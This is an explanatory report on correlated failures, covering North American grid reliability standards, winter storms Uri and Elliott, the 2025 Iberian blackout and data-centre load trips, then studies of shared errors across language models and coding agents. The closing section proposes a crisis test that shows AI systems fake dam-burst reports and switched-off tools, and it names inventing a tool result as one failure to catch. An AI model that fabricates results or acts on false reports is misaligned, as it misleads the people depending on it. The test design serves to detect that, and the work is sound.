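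The test should use the agents that firms actually run, with their own instructions and data, because the same model can behave differently at two firms. Firms would be reluctant to reveal these details, but they could supply each agent as a sealed program, as the developers of the aircraft software ACAS X did for Lee and colleagues. A search program could then vary the headlines to find the most plausible news that would push k above 1.

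## How electricity planners prepare for failures that arrive together

An electricity grid can suffer a chain reaction much like the one regulators fear in markets. When a power line fails, its electricity shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. Grid planners have tested for this for decades, and North American rules require them to. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these rules, called reliability standards, which become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

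### The N-1 rule and the list of failures

The basic principle is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements to keep working after losing any one of them. Suppose three identical lines bring 900 megawatts (MW) to a city. Each can safely carry 400 MW and normally carries 300, so an inspector looking at one line would find it well within its limit. But if one line fails, the other two must carry 450 MW each. To comply, the operator has to limit the total to 800 MW or build a fourth line.

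Testing the failure of each element on its own is manageable, since a grid with 10,000 elements needs 10,000 tests. Testing every pair would take about 50 million tests, and every group of three about 167 billion. Planners therefore concentrate on the combinations that one cause could produce. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001) specifies which combinations they have to study.

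| Type of event | Example | What the standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| Single failure | One line, generator or transformer | The grid stays within its limits, generally without cutting off other customers |
| Failure with faulty protection | A short circuit, and a circuit breaker that doesn't open | The grid stays within its limits, with power cuts allowed only at lower transmission voltages |
| Two failures with one cause | Two lines on the same towers | The grid stays within its limits, but may cut off some customers |
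| Extreme event | A whole substation, or two power stations that depend on one gas pipeline | Planners study the effects and consider precautions |

The extreme events include wildfires, hurricanes, cyberattacks and the loss of a body of water that cools several power stations. An open category covers other events that operating experience suggests. If a study shows that one of these would cause a cascade, planners must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but the standard doesn't require them to carry any out. This is a sensible compromise, because a rule that made every grid withstand every hurricane would be unaffordable and would give planners a reason to leave the worst cases off the list.

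The current version, TPL-001-5.1, became enforceable on 1 July 2023, according to Texas RE (2024), which oversees compliance in Texas. Companies had until July 2025 to write plans for correcting the weaknesses they found. These include single points of failure in protection systems, where one broken component could prevent a faulty line from disconnecting. Companies then have another 48 months to deal with these single points of failure.

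### Studying a heatwave or a freeze as one event

A heatwave raises demand while reducing the output of power plants and the amount of electricity that lines can carry. It does the same in neighbouring regions, so they have little to spare. Removing a line from a model of an ordinary day is therefore a poor test of how the grid would cope. In *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* (2023), FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for such conditions.

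NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, or TPL-008, requires planners in each zone to agree on an extreme heat event and an extreme cold event, and then check how the grid would perform in each. NERC supplies the events from 43 years of weather records, and planners must repeat the assessment at least every five years, according to FERC.

Starting from real weather keeps the variables consistent with each other, as Breuer and colleagues recommend for bank scenarios. But 43 years of records may be too short to include a rare event. A freeze with a 1% chance of occurring in any year has only a 35% chance of appearing in them.

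FERC approved TPL-008 in February 2025, but most of it isn't in force yet. The first requirement, which makes planners settle who is responsible for what, took effect in April 2026. The next five take effect in April 2028, and the rest, including the assessment itself, in April 2030 (Kang, 2025, *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*).

### How planners estimate the chance of a shortage

Planners also have to make sure enough power plants will be working when demand is high. *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America* (Murphy, Apt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method. Planners calculate the share of time that each plant was unexpectedly out of service, combine these shares into a probability distribution for the total capacity available, and work out how much reserve they need. A common target in North America is a shortage on no more than one day in ten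 years.

The weak point is how planners combine the shares. Most methods assume that plants fail independently and that each plant's chance of failure is the same in every hour of the year.

If a region has ten equal plants that are each out of service 5% of the time and fail independently, the probability that four or more are out at once is about 0.0010. If instead 1% of hours are so cold that each plant fails with probability 0.4, each must fail with a probability of about 0.046 in all other hours to keep the average at 5%. The probability of losing four or more then rises to about 0.0070.

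| Plants out at once | Hours a year if failures are independent | Hours a year with the cold spells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 755 | 741 |
| 4 or more | 9 | 61 |
| 6 or more | 0.02 | 15 |

The first row shows why planners could use the wrong model for years without noticing. Having only a few plants out at once is about equally common in both models, and slightly rarer in the one with cold spells. But the models' predictions differ sevenfold for four plants out at once and about 600-fold for six. Nearly 90% of the hours with four or more plants out fall in the coldest 1% of the year, when people also need the most heating.

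Assuming that plants fail independently also makes extra plants look more useful than they are. If the region needs seven working plants, it runs short when four of its ten fail. With two more plants, it would run short only when six of twelve failed. A planner who assumed independence would expect the extra plants to cut shortages from nine hours a year to six minutes. With cold spells included, they would cut shortages from 61 hours to 29. Insulating the original ten plants, so that each fails 10% of the time in the cold instead of 40%, would cut shortages to eight hours with no new plants. As in the beta-factor model, adding copies helps much less than reducing the effect of the shared cause.

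### Evidence from 1,845 generators

Murphy, Sowell and Apt (2019), in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, tested how much of this happens in practice. They used 23 years of records for 1,845 generators in the area served by PJM, which runs the largest electricity market in the United States.

Their model has two states for each generator, available or at least partly out of service. In every hour, an available generator may fail and a failed one may recover. The usual method keeps those probabilities constant. Murphy and colleagues instead made them depend on the temperature at the nearest suitable weather station and on total demand for electricity. The probability that an available generator stays available for another hour is

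Q = 1/(1 + e^(−βX))

where X lists the conditions in that hour and β records how strongly the generator responds to each one. The generators still fail independently once the temperature and demand are known. Simultaneous failures come from the fact that many generators experience the same cold at the same time, just as in the ten-plant example.

The researchers fitted the model to data up to 2015 and tested it on 2016–2018. The correlation between simulated and actual weekly outages was 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the usual method. Gas and diesel generators were worst affected by cold, and nuclear plants by heat. Planners using the usual method would have bought too little reserve for about ten events since 2000 and too much the rest of the time, so better modelling might save money as well as prevent blackouts. A follow-up paper, *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent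 electric generator availability* (Murphy, Lavin and Apt, 2020), found that PJM could reduce the capacity it needs by setting monthly targets.

A correlation of 0.67 leaves a lot of the variation unexplained, and weekly averages hide the worst hours. The model's largest underestimates came during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the "polar vortex" freeze of 2014. Sandy did its damage without extreme temperatures. In 2014, many plants ran out of fuel, and the model didn't track fuel shortages separately.

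### Winter storms Uri and Elliott

Two later storms caused much larger losses. Uri hit Texas and neighbouring states in February 2021, and Elliott hit the eastern half of the country in December 2022. FERC, NERC and the regional reliability organisations investigated both.

| | Uri, 2021 | Elliott, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating units that failed, lost output or couldn't start | 1,045 | 1,702 |
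| Capacity lost | 34,000 MW unavailable in Texas, on average, for over two days | 90,500 MW of unplanned losses at the worst moment |
| Demand that operators cut off on purpose | About 20,000 MW in Texas | About 5,400 MW |
| Share of outages due to freezing | 44% | 31% |
| Share due to fuel problems | 31% | 24% |
| Share due to mechanical or electrical faults | 21% | 41% |

The loss in Texas was nearly half of the state's record winter demand at the time. More than 200 people died. Most of the fuel problems involved natural gas, because wells and processing plants froze too. Some also lost electricity when operators began cutting off customers, which reduced the supply of gas to power plants. A planner who treated fuel and electricity as separate risks would have missed this feedback loop.

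The Elliott inquiry found that mechanical faults also became more common as temperatures fell, so the same cold largely explains all three causes in the table.

In both storms, about 80% of the outages from freezing happened at temperatures warmer than the minimum operating temperature in the plant's own documents. A test based on those documents would have passed plants that then failed, so planners need evidence of how a plant performs in the cold in addition to its owner's figures. A city has the same problem when it asks a robotaxi company how many cars its remote staff can handle.

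Texas also came close to a complete collapse. Losing generation lowers the frequency of the alternating current, and generators disconnect automatically to prevent damage if it stays low too long. The frequency remained below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, automatic settings would have disconnected about 17,000 MW more generation.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

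Spain and Portugal had no extreme weather when their grid collapsed at 12:33 PM on 28 April 2025. The problem was high voltage, not a shortage of power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened an expert panel, which published its factual report that October.

In the half hour before the collapse, the grid went through two periods of swings in voltage and frequency. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but these measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push it up. Power plants help hold the voltage down by absorbing what engineers call reactive power, so if a plant doing this disconnects, the voltage rises further.

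At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off about 355 MW of generation. Its protection had detected high voltage on the generator side, although the voltage on the main grid side was still within its permitted range. About 20 seconds later, more than 700 MW of solar power disconnected in Badajoz, followed almost at once by over 900 MW of wind and solar power in several provinces. Each loss raised the voltage for the plants still connected, and by 12:33:24 the whole system was down.

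Each loss of generation would have looked manageable to anyone who counted only megawatts. The loss at Granada was about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the grid is supposed to survive losing a whole one. The total lost before the final collapse, about 2,500 MW, was below the 3,000 MW that continental Europe keeps reserves to cover.

An invented example shows how a list of single failures can miss such a cascade. Ten solar plants disconnect at different voltages, the first at 436 kilovolts, the second at 437, and so on up to 445. Losing any plant raises the voltage by 1.2 kilovolts.

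| Voltage before the first failure | Voltage after it | Further plants lost |
|---|---|---|
| 430.0 | 431.2 | 0 |
| 434.7 | 435.9 | 0 |
| 434.9 | 436.1 | 10 |

The first failure here is that some other plant in the area shuts down. If the voltage starts at 434.9 kilovolts, this pushes it just past the first solar plant's limit. That plant then disconnects, which pushes the voltage past the next plant's limit. A planner who tested the loss of every plant at a starting voltage of 430 kilovolts would find no problem, and testing more plants wouldn't help. The test also has to vary the starting conditions and include the settings at which equipment disconnects itself.

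### The data centres that left the grid in Virginia

In the United States, some of the least understood of those settings are on customers' equipment. At about 7 PM on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. About 1,500 MW of demand then dropped off the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that all of it came from data centres and that their own equipment had disconnected them.

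Most faults on power lines are brief, so automatic equipment switches a line back on in case the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage. The voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, falling to between 25% and 40% of normal for no more than 0.07 seconds each time.

Data centres switch to batteries during a voltage dip and usually return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. However, many also count the dips. Typically, after three in one minute, the site moves to its backup supply and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand. NERC recorded the time of each dip, so readers can follow the count.

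| Dip | Seconds after the first | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. If the sites had waited for a fourth dip, they would have disconnected about five seconds later. With a limit of five dips, the counting scheme would not have disconnected them at all, although their equipment would have had to cope with more dips.

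The line's protection worked, and the data centres kept running. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong, but companies had copied the same reference designs from site to site, and "correlated design produced correlated tripping". One data centre tested alone would have passed, and losing it would hardly have affected the grid.

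The event did little harm. Suddenly losing demand makes frequency and voltage rise, because the generators are then producing too much. The frequency reached 60.047 hertz instead of 60, and operators had to bring the voltage down from 7% above normal. But NERC pointed out that planners had prepared for sudden losses of generation, but not of demand on this scale.

### A larger repeat, and the new rules

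NERC published its review in January 2025. A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* gives preliminary findings on the July event from PJM and the local utility, Dominion. A line failed in northern Virginia, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. As in Spain, the first disconnections helped cause more. They raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW to disconnect.

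Total demand in PJM fell by about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two waves combined. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. Its account describes a single fault that the grid cleared normally and mentions no repeated dips, so relaxing the counting schemes would probably not have prevented this event. The 2024 review had identified a real weakness, but data centres could also disconnect for other reasons.

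Regulators had started to act by then. To cover the period until permanent standards were ready, NERC issued an alert in May 2026 telling grid companies to take essential actions on data centres and other large computing sites (NERC, 2026). Six days before the July event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directed NERC to file the first standards by 31 December and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027.

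The first standards won't specify how large a disturbance a data centre has to stay connected through. NERC expects to deal with that in 2027. As of October, its draft covered sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

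PJM's proposal goes further than NERC's first phase. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) reports that the proposal would introduce ride-through requirements on 16 January 2027 for sites of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would get at least a year. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such sites and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. The July event removed load equal to 38% of the present total. If the total reached 40,000 MW, the same share would be about 15,000 MW, so delaying the requirements could lead to a much larger loss.

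The 50 MW threshold can also miss smaller sites that share equipment. A hundred 40 MW sites with the same equipment could drop 4,000 MW at once, more than the grid lost in July, and none of them would have to comply. A threshold based on the size of each site makes sense for faults that start at one site, but for a shared setting, the regulator needs to know how much demand depends on it.

### What could carry over to AI

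A mandatory list of failures would suit AI fleets. For robotaxis, it could require each company to show that its cars would keep traffic lanes clear after losing the mobile network, the remote-assistance centre or a cloud region. It could also include pairs of failures with a common cause, such as a power cut that also disables mobile masts, and a group of extreme events that companies only have to study. As in the bank tests, every company would face the same scenarios.

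The list would be incomplete, as TPL-001's was when the data centres disconnected. But failures of a mobile network or a cloud provider are familiar, and regulators could require tests of them now. The Iberian blackout suggests running each test from several starting conditions, including ones where the fleet is already busy or low on charge.

Regulators could also copy the way Texas planners treat missing information. According to Savalia, when a data centre's settings are in doubt, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, tells planners to assume that it will disconnect and not reconnect if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds. If a company can show that its site withstands more than this, planners use a less pessimistic assumption. A city could assume that every robotaxi stops in its lane when the network fails, until the company proves otherwise. This would give companies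 a reason to disclose the information that Waymo and Baidu have kept private.

Weather is a shared variable for robotaxis, as it is for power plants. A company could estimate separately how often its cars need help in normal conditions, in a storm and in a blackout, instead of using one average. Total demand might be a similar variable for hosted models, because all of a developer's customers compete for the same machines. Such a variable is harder to find for wrong answers. Planners can detect a freeze with a thermometer, but developers may not know which property of a question makes many copies of a model fail on it.

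Revising the rules after each event is worth copying, though at a faster pace. In February 2024, FERC approved two of the cold-weather standards that came out of the Uri inquiry, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*, three years after Uri and more than a year after Elliott. An AI company may replace its software many times in three years. The published reviews are a more useful model than the rule changes, because NERC explained the Virginia event in detail within six months without naming any data-centre company. By contrast, Baidu's competitors still can't learn as much about what stopped its cars in Wuhan.

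Grid planners have an advantage that AI developers mostly lack. Electricity follows known equations, so planners can calculate how power will flow after a line fails without disconnecting the line. No comparable equations predict how a language model will respond to a new kind of question, so testers have to run the model. Even on the grid, the equations were of little help with data centres until planners knew the data centres' settings.

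Electricity planners also have the advantage of a long record of failures. Generators last for decades, and plant operators in PJM's area have to report outages at generators of any size. Even so, Murphy and colleagues had to drop 734 of their 1,845 generators because those units had failed or recovered too few times to support a reliable estimate. AI models often stay in service for only a year or two, which is too short to build a comparable record.

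## Red teaming for errors that many models share

In ordinary red teaming, testers try to make one model fail and count how often they succeed. This helps the developer fix that model, but it doesn't show whether a model from another company would have failed on the same inputs. A hospital that plans to switch models in an emergency needs to know this. To find out, testers have to run several models on the same inputs and look for those that make every model fail.

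### Measuring joint errors

Suppose two models each give wrong answers to 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. If testers find that both are wrong on 6%, the error correlation is

(0.06 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.56

The numerator is how much more often both models fail together than they would by chance, and the denominator is the largest excess possible at these error rates. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the models always fail on the same questions. At 0.56, the second model correctly answers only 40% of the questions the first gets wrong, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

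In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) instead divides the joint failure rate by the rate expected if failures were independent, which gives a ratio of 6 here. Ghanem applies this ratio to software that one model writes and another checks. A ratio above 1 means that the checker misses the writer's flaws more often than it misses flaws from other sources.

A high correlation doesn't prove that two models share a flaw, because some questions are hard for every model. Suppose a sixth of the questions are hard. Each model gets 60% of those wrong, independently of the other, and makes no errors on the rest. Each model's error rate is then 10%, both are wrong on 6% of questions, and the correlation is 0.56, as before.

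In another pair, both models have learned the same false beliefs. These beliefs make both models fail on about 5.8% of questions, and their other errors are independent. Each model in this pair also has an error rate of 10%, and the joint rate is also 6%. The tester can tell the two pairs apart only by adding more models of the same kind.

| Number of models | All wrong if errors are independent | All wrong if some questions are hard | All wrong if models share false beliefs |
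|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.3% | 5.8% |

Adding models still helps if difficulty explains the correlation, but it is almost useless if shared beliefs explain it, much like adding pumps in the beta-factor model.

### The 1986 experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The usual reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently.

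Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities work separately to write a simple anti-missile program from the same specification. The program checks radar data against 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

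Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Some other students recognised that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

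About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, ordinary testing can make each program more reliable while leaving behind mostly shared faults.

They were careful not to conclude that using several versions is useless. Their result came from short programs written for one problem, and it showed only that calculations that assume independence can overestimate reliability. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Joint failures at those rates would be too rare to count.

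### How a more accurate model can make decisions worse

Sharing a model can also do harm when nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

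In this invented example, the pool has two good candidates and one bad one.

| | Human evaluator | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the bad candidate first | 10% | 5% |
| Ranks the bad candidate second | 30% | 28% |
| Chance that either firm hires the bad candidate, if both use this method | 32.5% | 33% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so the bad candidate gets a job 33% of the time. If they use separate human evaluators, the firm that hires second gets a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates, and the risk is slightly lower even though each evaluator is less accurate than the algorithm. Yet each firm reduces its own risk by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, for any level of human accuracy there is some algorithm that each firm does better to choose,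 even though the overall result is worse when both use it.

The loss in the example is tiny, and there is a limit to how large it can get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when each firm chooses its best method, the hires are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible combination of methods, however many firms there are. The proof assumes, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without that assumption, the loss has no limit. An unfamiliar crisis could break the assumption by making a shared model consistently prefer the worse option, so the result is reassuring mainly for ordinary conditions.

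### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and asked each model for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

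| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number that independence predicts | 127 | 115 |

The AI programs had 3.7 times as many joint failures as expected if they failed independently, compared with ten times for the students. The lower ratio doesn't show that AI programmers are more independent, because one AI program failed so often that its failures would coincide with those of other programs by chance. That program accounts for about three quarters of the 115 expected joint failures. Without it, about 30 would be expected, but there would still be at least 419.

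One geometric mistake caused most of the failures. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, but a much smaller one would cover them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

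Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, taking the majority result in each group. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The researchers consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with AI is useful.

Voting removed most of the separate mistakes but left a shared one. The groups that failed did so on an average of 416 inputs, and none failed on more than 419, so nearly all of them probably had the same fault. None of the programs written with Codex failed, so a group of three of those would have been safer than a typical mixed group.

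The same pattern appears in a wider range of tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

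### What predicts shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on exam questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

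Models agreed on more errors if they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed on more errors, even after the researchers accounted for those features. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

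Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random and independent. Some of these applicants were probably weak, so not every rejection was an error, but applying to more firms helped much less than an applicant might expect.

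Forecasting studies have reported even higher correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and describes the three models as effectively a single oracle with some noise.

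That conclusion is too strong, because this measure produces high correlations even without a shared bias. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two people forecast events that happen half the time, and each tosses their own coin to choose between 40% and 60%. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.96. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

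In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict shared errors without giving the models an exam. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. Two responses that compress much better together than apart have a similar structure. The researchers adjusted for each response's length and the characters it used.

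Models with less similar structures shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The correlation between structural difference and shared errors averaged only −0.22 after accounting for accuracy and similarity in meaning. It was about half as strong when the researchers used a better tool to measure meaning, though it held up well with other versions of their measure. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers accounted for structure.

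They then ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models and chose the 200 most diverse. Under majority voting, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The improvement is small, partly because even models from 20 different providers had similar structures. But the method needs only ordinary responses, so a customer without access to the models' weights could use it to choose a backup.

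### Whether stronger models fail together more often

Kim and colleagues report that a separate study by Goel and colleagues also found errors to be more alike among more capable models. Ross and colleagues saw a similar pattern in trading decisions. More capable models may still fail together less often, because they make fewer errors overall.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 10% | 4% |
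| Error correlation | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both models wrong | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Share of one model's errors that the other gets right | 63% | 38% |

The stronger pair is safer, but its second model contributes less to that safety. A company that upgraded both models and assumed the second would still be right in 63% of the cases the first got wrong would expect a joint failure rate of 1.5%, well below the true 2.5%.

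The evidence that stronger models make more similar errors is also open to dispute. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some became slightly negative. Many models may therefore seem to share flaws only because they find the same questions hard.

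However, the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If every model has the same false belief, any question about it will look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost disappeared. The correlation returned as they added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right. They prove that a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can account for any pattern of joint errors, and conclude that the data aren't yet enough to tell which explanation is correct.

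Researchers could measure difficulty without using language models, for example by giving the same questions to people. If most people answer a question correctly and every model gets it wrong, difficulty is a poor explanation for the error. A hospital's patients would get bad advice in either case, but the cause affects the remedy. A human expert could correct a false belief that only the models share, but might do no better than the models on a question that is hard for everyone.

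### The dispute over mixing models

Ross and colleagues doubted that mixing providers would help AI traders, but didn't test it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested mixtures in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They asked 15 small and medium-sized models for quantities that people can only estimate, and averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale.

Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. The answers varied a little around the same wrong value, and averaging removed only the variation. Letting copies of the model debate reduced their disagreement by 93% but barely changed the error they shared, so agreement after a debate is weak evidence that the answer is right.

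Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those same models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than copies of the best single model.

Supporters and critics of mixing models are partly making different comparisons, because a mixture often beats copies of an average model but can still lose to copies of the best one. Supporters can cite Nogueira and colleagues, whose mixed groups gained more from voting than groups from one model. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, however, a shared geometric mistake persisted across companies and programming languages, which supports the critics.

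Models bought from different companies can also share errors. Ghanem points out that they may have learned from the same public text, may descend from the same earlier model, and may use the same search tools. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares product recommendations from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The models often chose different brands, but their failures matched in 95.1% of cases, mostly because neither had found the brand in question, so combining their answers couldn't recover it.

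Inputs designed to mislead one model can also mislead related ones, so switching models is not a reliable defence against a deliberate attack.

The best choice of backup depends on its purpose. Suppose the main model is wrong on 5% of questions. Backup X is wrong on 6%, including 3% that the main model also gets wrong. Backup Y is wrong on 8%, but only 1% are questions the main model also gets wrong. X is the better replacement if the main model goes offline, because then only the backup's own error rate matters. Y is better for checking the main model's answers, because it is right on four fifths of the questions the main model gets wrong, compared with two fifths for X. A company that chose its backup from a leaderboard would pick X for both jobs, because leaderboards rank models by their overall error rates.

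A fixed rule or a mathematical proof is sometimes a better check than a language model. It can catch errors that every model makes, but only errors of the kind it was built to cover. For example, a rule that compares a drug dose with an official maximum doesn't depend on what any model has learned.

### Training models to fail separately

Developers could also try to prevent shared errors during training. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a method that produces k models from one dataset, perhaps for k banks that decide on loans. Each model has to be accurate by itself, and together the models should have a low conjunctive error, which is the probability that all k get the same case wrong. For a good borrower who applies to five banks, this is the chance that all five refuse.

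Some errors come from random choices during training, such as the model's starting values, and training again with different choices may correct them. Other errors come from the data, and a new model trained on the same data will tend to repeat them.

The paper's main result concerns errors from random choices. Let q be the probability that one training run gets a particular case wrong, and suppose q is below one half. Imagine training twice with the same random choices but on different samples of data. Let ρ be an upper limit on the probability that the two models disagree about any given case. If a developer trains k models on one dataset with fresh random choices each time, the conjunctive error on that case is at most

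(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets.

When ρ is low, the models depend less on which data the developer happened to collect, so new random choices are more likely to correct an error. With q at 10% and ρ at 0.0001, the limit is 4.4% for two models and 0.04% for five. But the limit may not hold for up to 1% of datasets, and training more models doesn't reduce that 1%. Such a low ρ would also require an enormous amount of data.

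Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to train each model on separate data, unless the developer needs a low ρ for another reason. If each of k models gets its own full-sized dataset, the conjunctive error is qᵏ. For three models with q at 10%, that is one in 1,000.

The paper also proves that no training method can avoid the need for more data in every case. Suppose one borrower in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and the dataset contains 3,000 borrowers. There is a 5% chance that none of them belongs to the group, in which case every model may reject its members. Dividing the borrowers among three models doesn't change that chance, because the group would be missing from all three parts. Collecting data on 6,000 borrowers would reduce it to 0.25%.

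These results cover yes-or-no decisions and assume that future cases come from the same population as the training data. A crisis can break that assumption by producing cases unlike any in the data. Many language-model products share pretrained parts, and Cohen and colleagues leave such models to future work. The theory is useful mainly for showing which shared errors a developer can reduce by retraining and which require new data.

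### A test for joint failure in a crisis

The measurements above come mostly from exam questions, forecasts and programming problems. A test for rare events would have to put the models in an emergency, and testers could build such a test from existing methods. They would choose several crisis conditions and give every system exactly the same ones.

| Condition | What the testers do | What might count as a failure |
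|---|---|---|
| False emergency reports | Show every system the same fake reports of a burst dam | Telling people to evacuate without checking an official source |
| Missing tools | Switch off maps, search or access to official alerts | Inventing a result instead of admitting that the tool is unavailable |
| Surge of identical requests | Send thousands of copies of one request within a minute | Not answering in time, or sending everyone to the same hospital |

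The surge has to happen all at once, because asking the same question a thousand times in a row would never fill a queue. The testers should also judge the answers together, because advice that is good for one patient, such as going to the nearest hospital, may not be good when 5,000 patients receive it.
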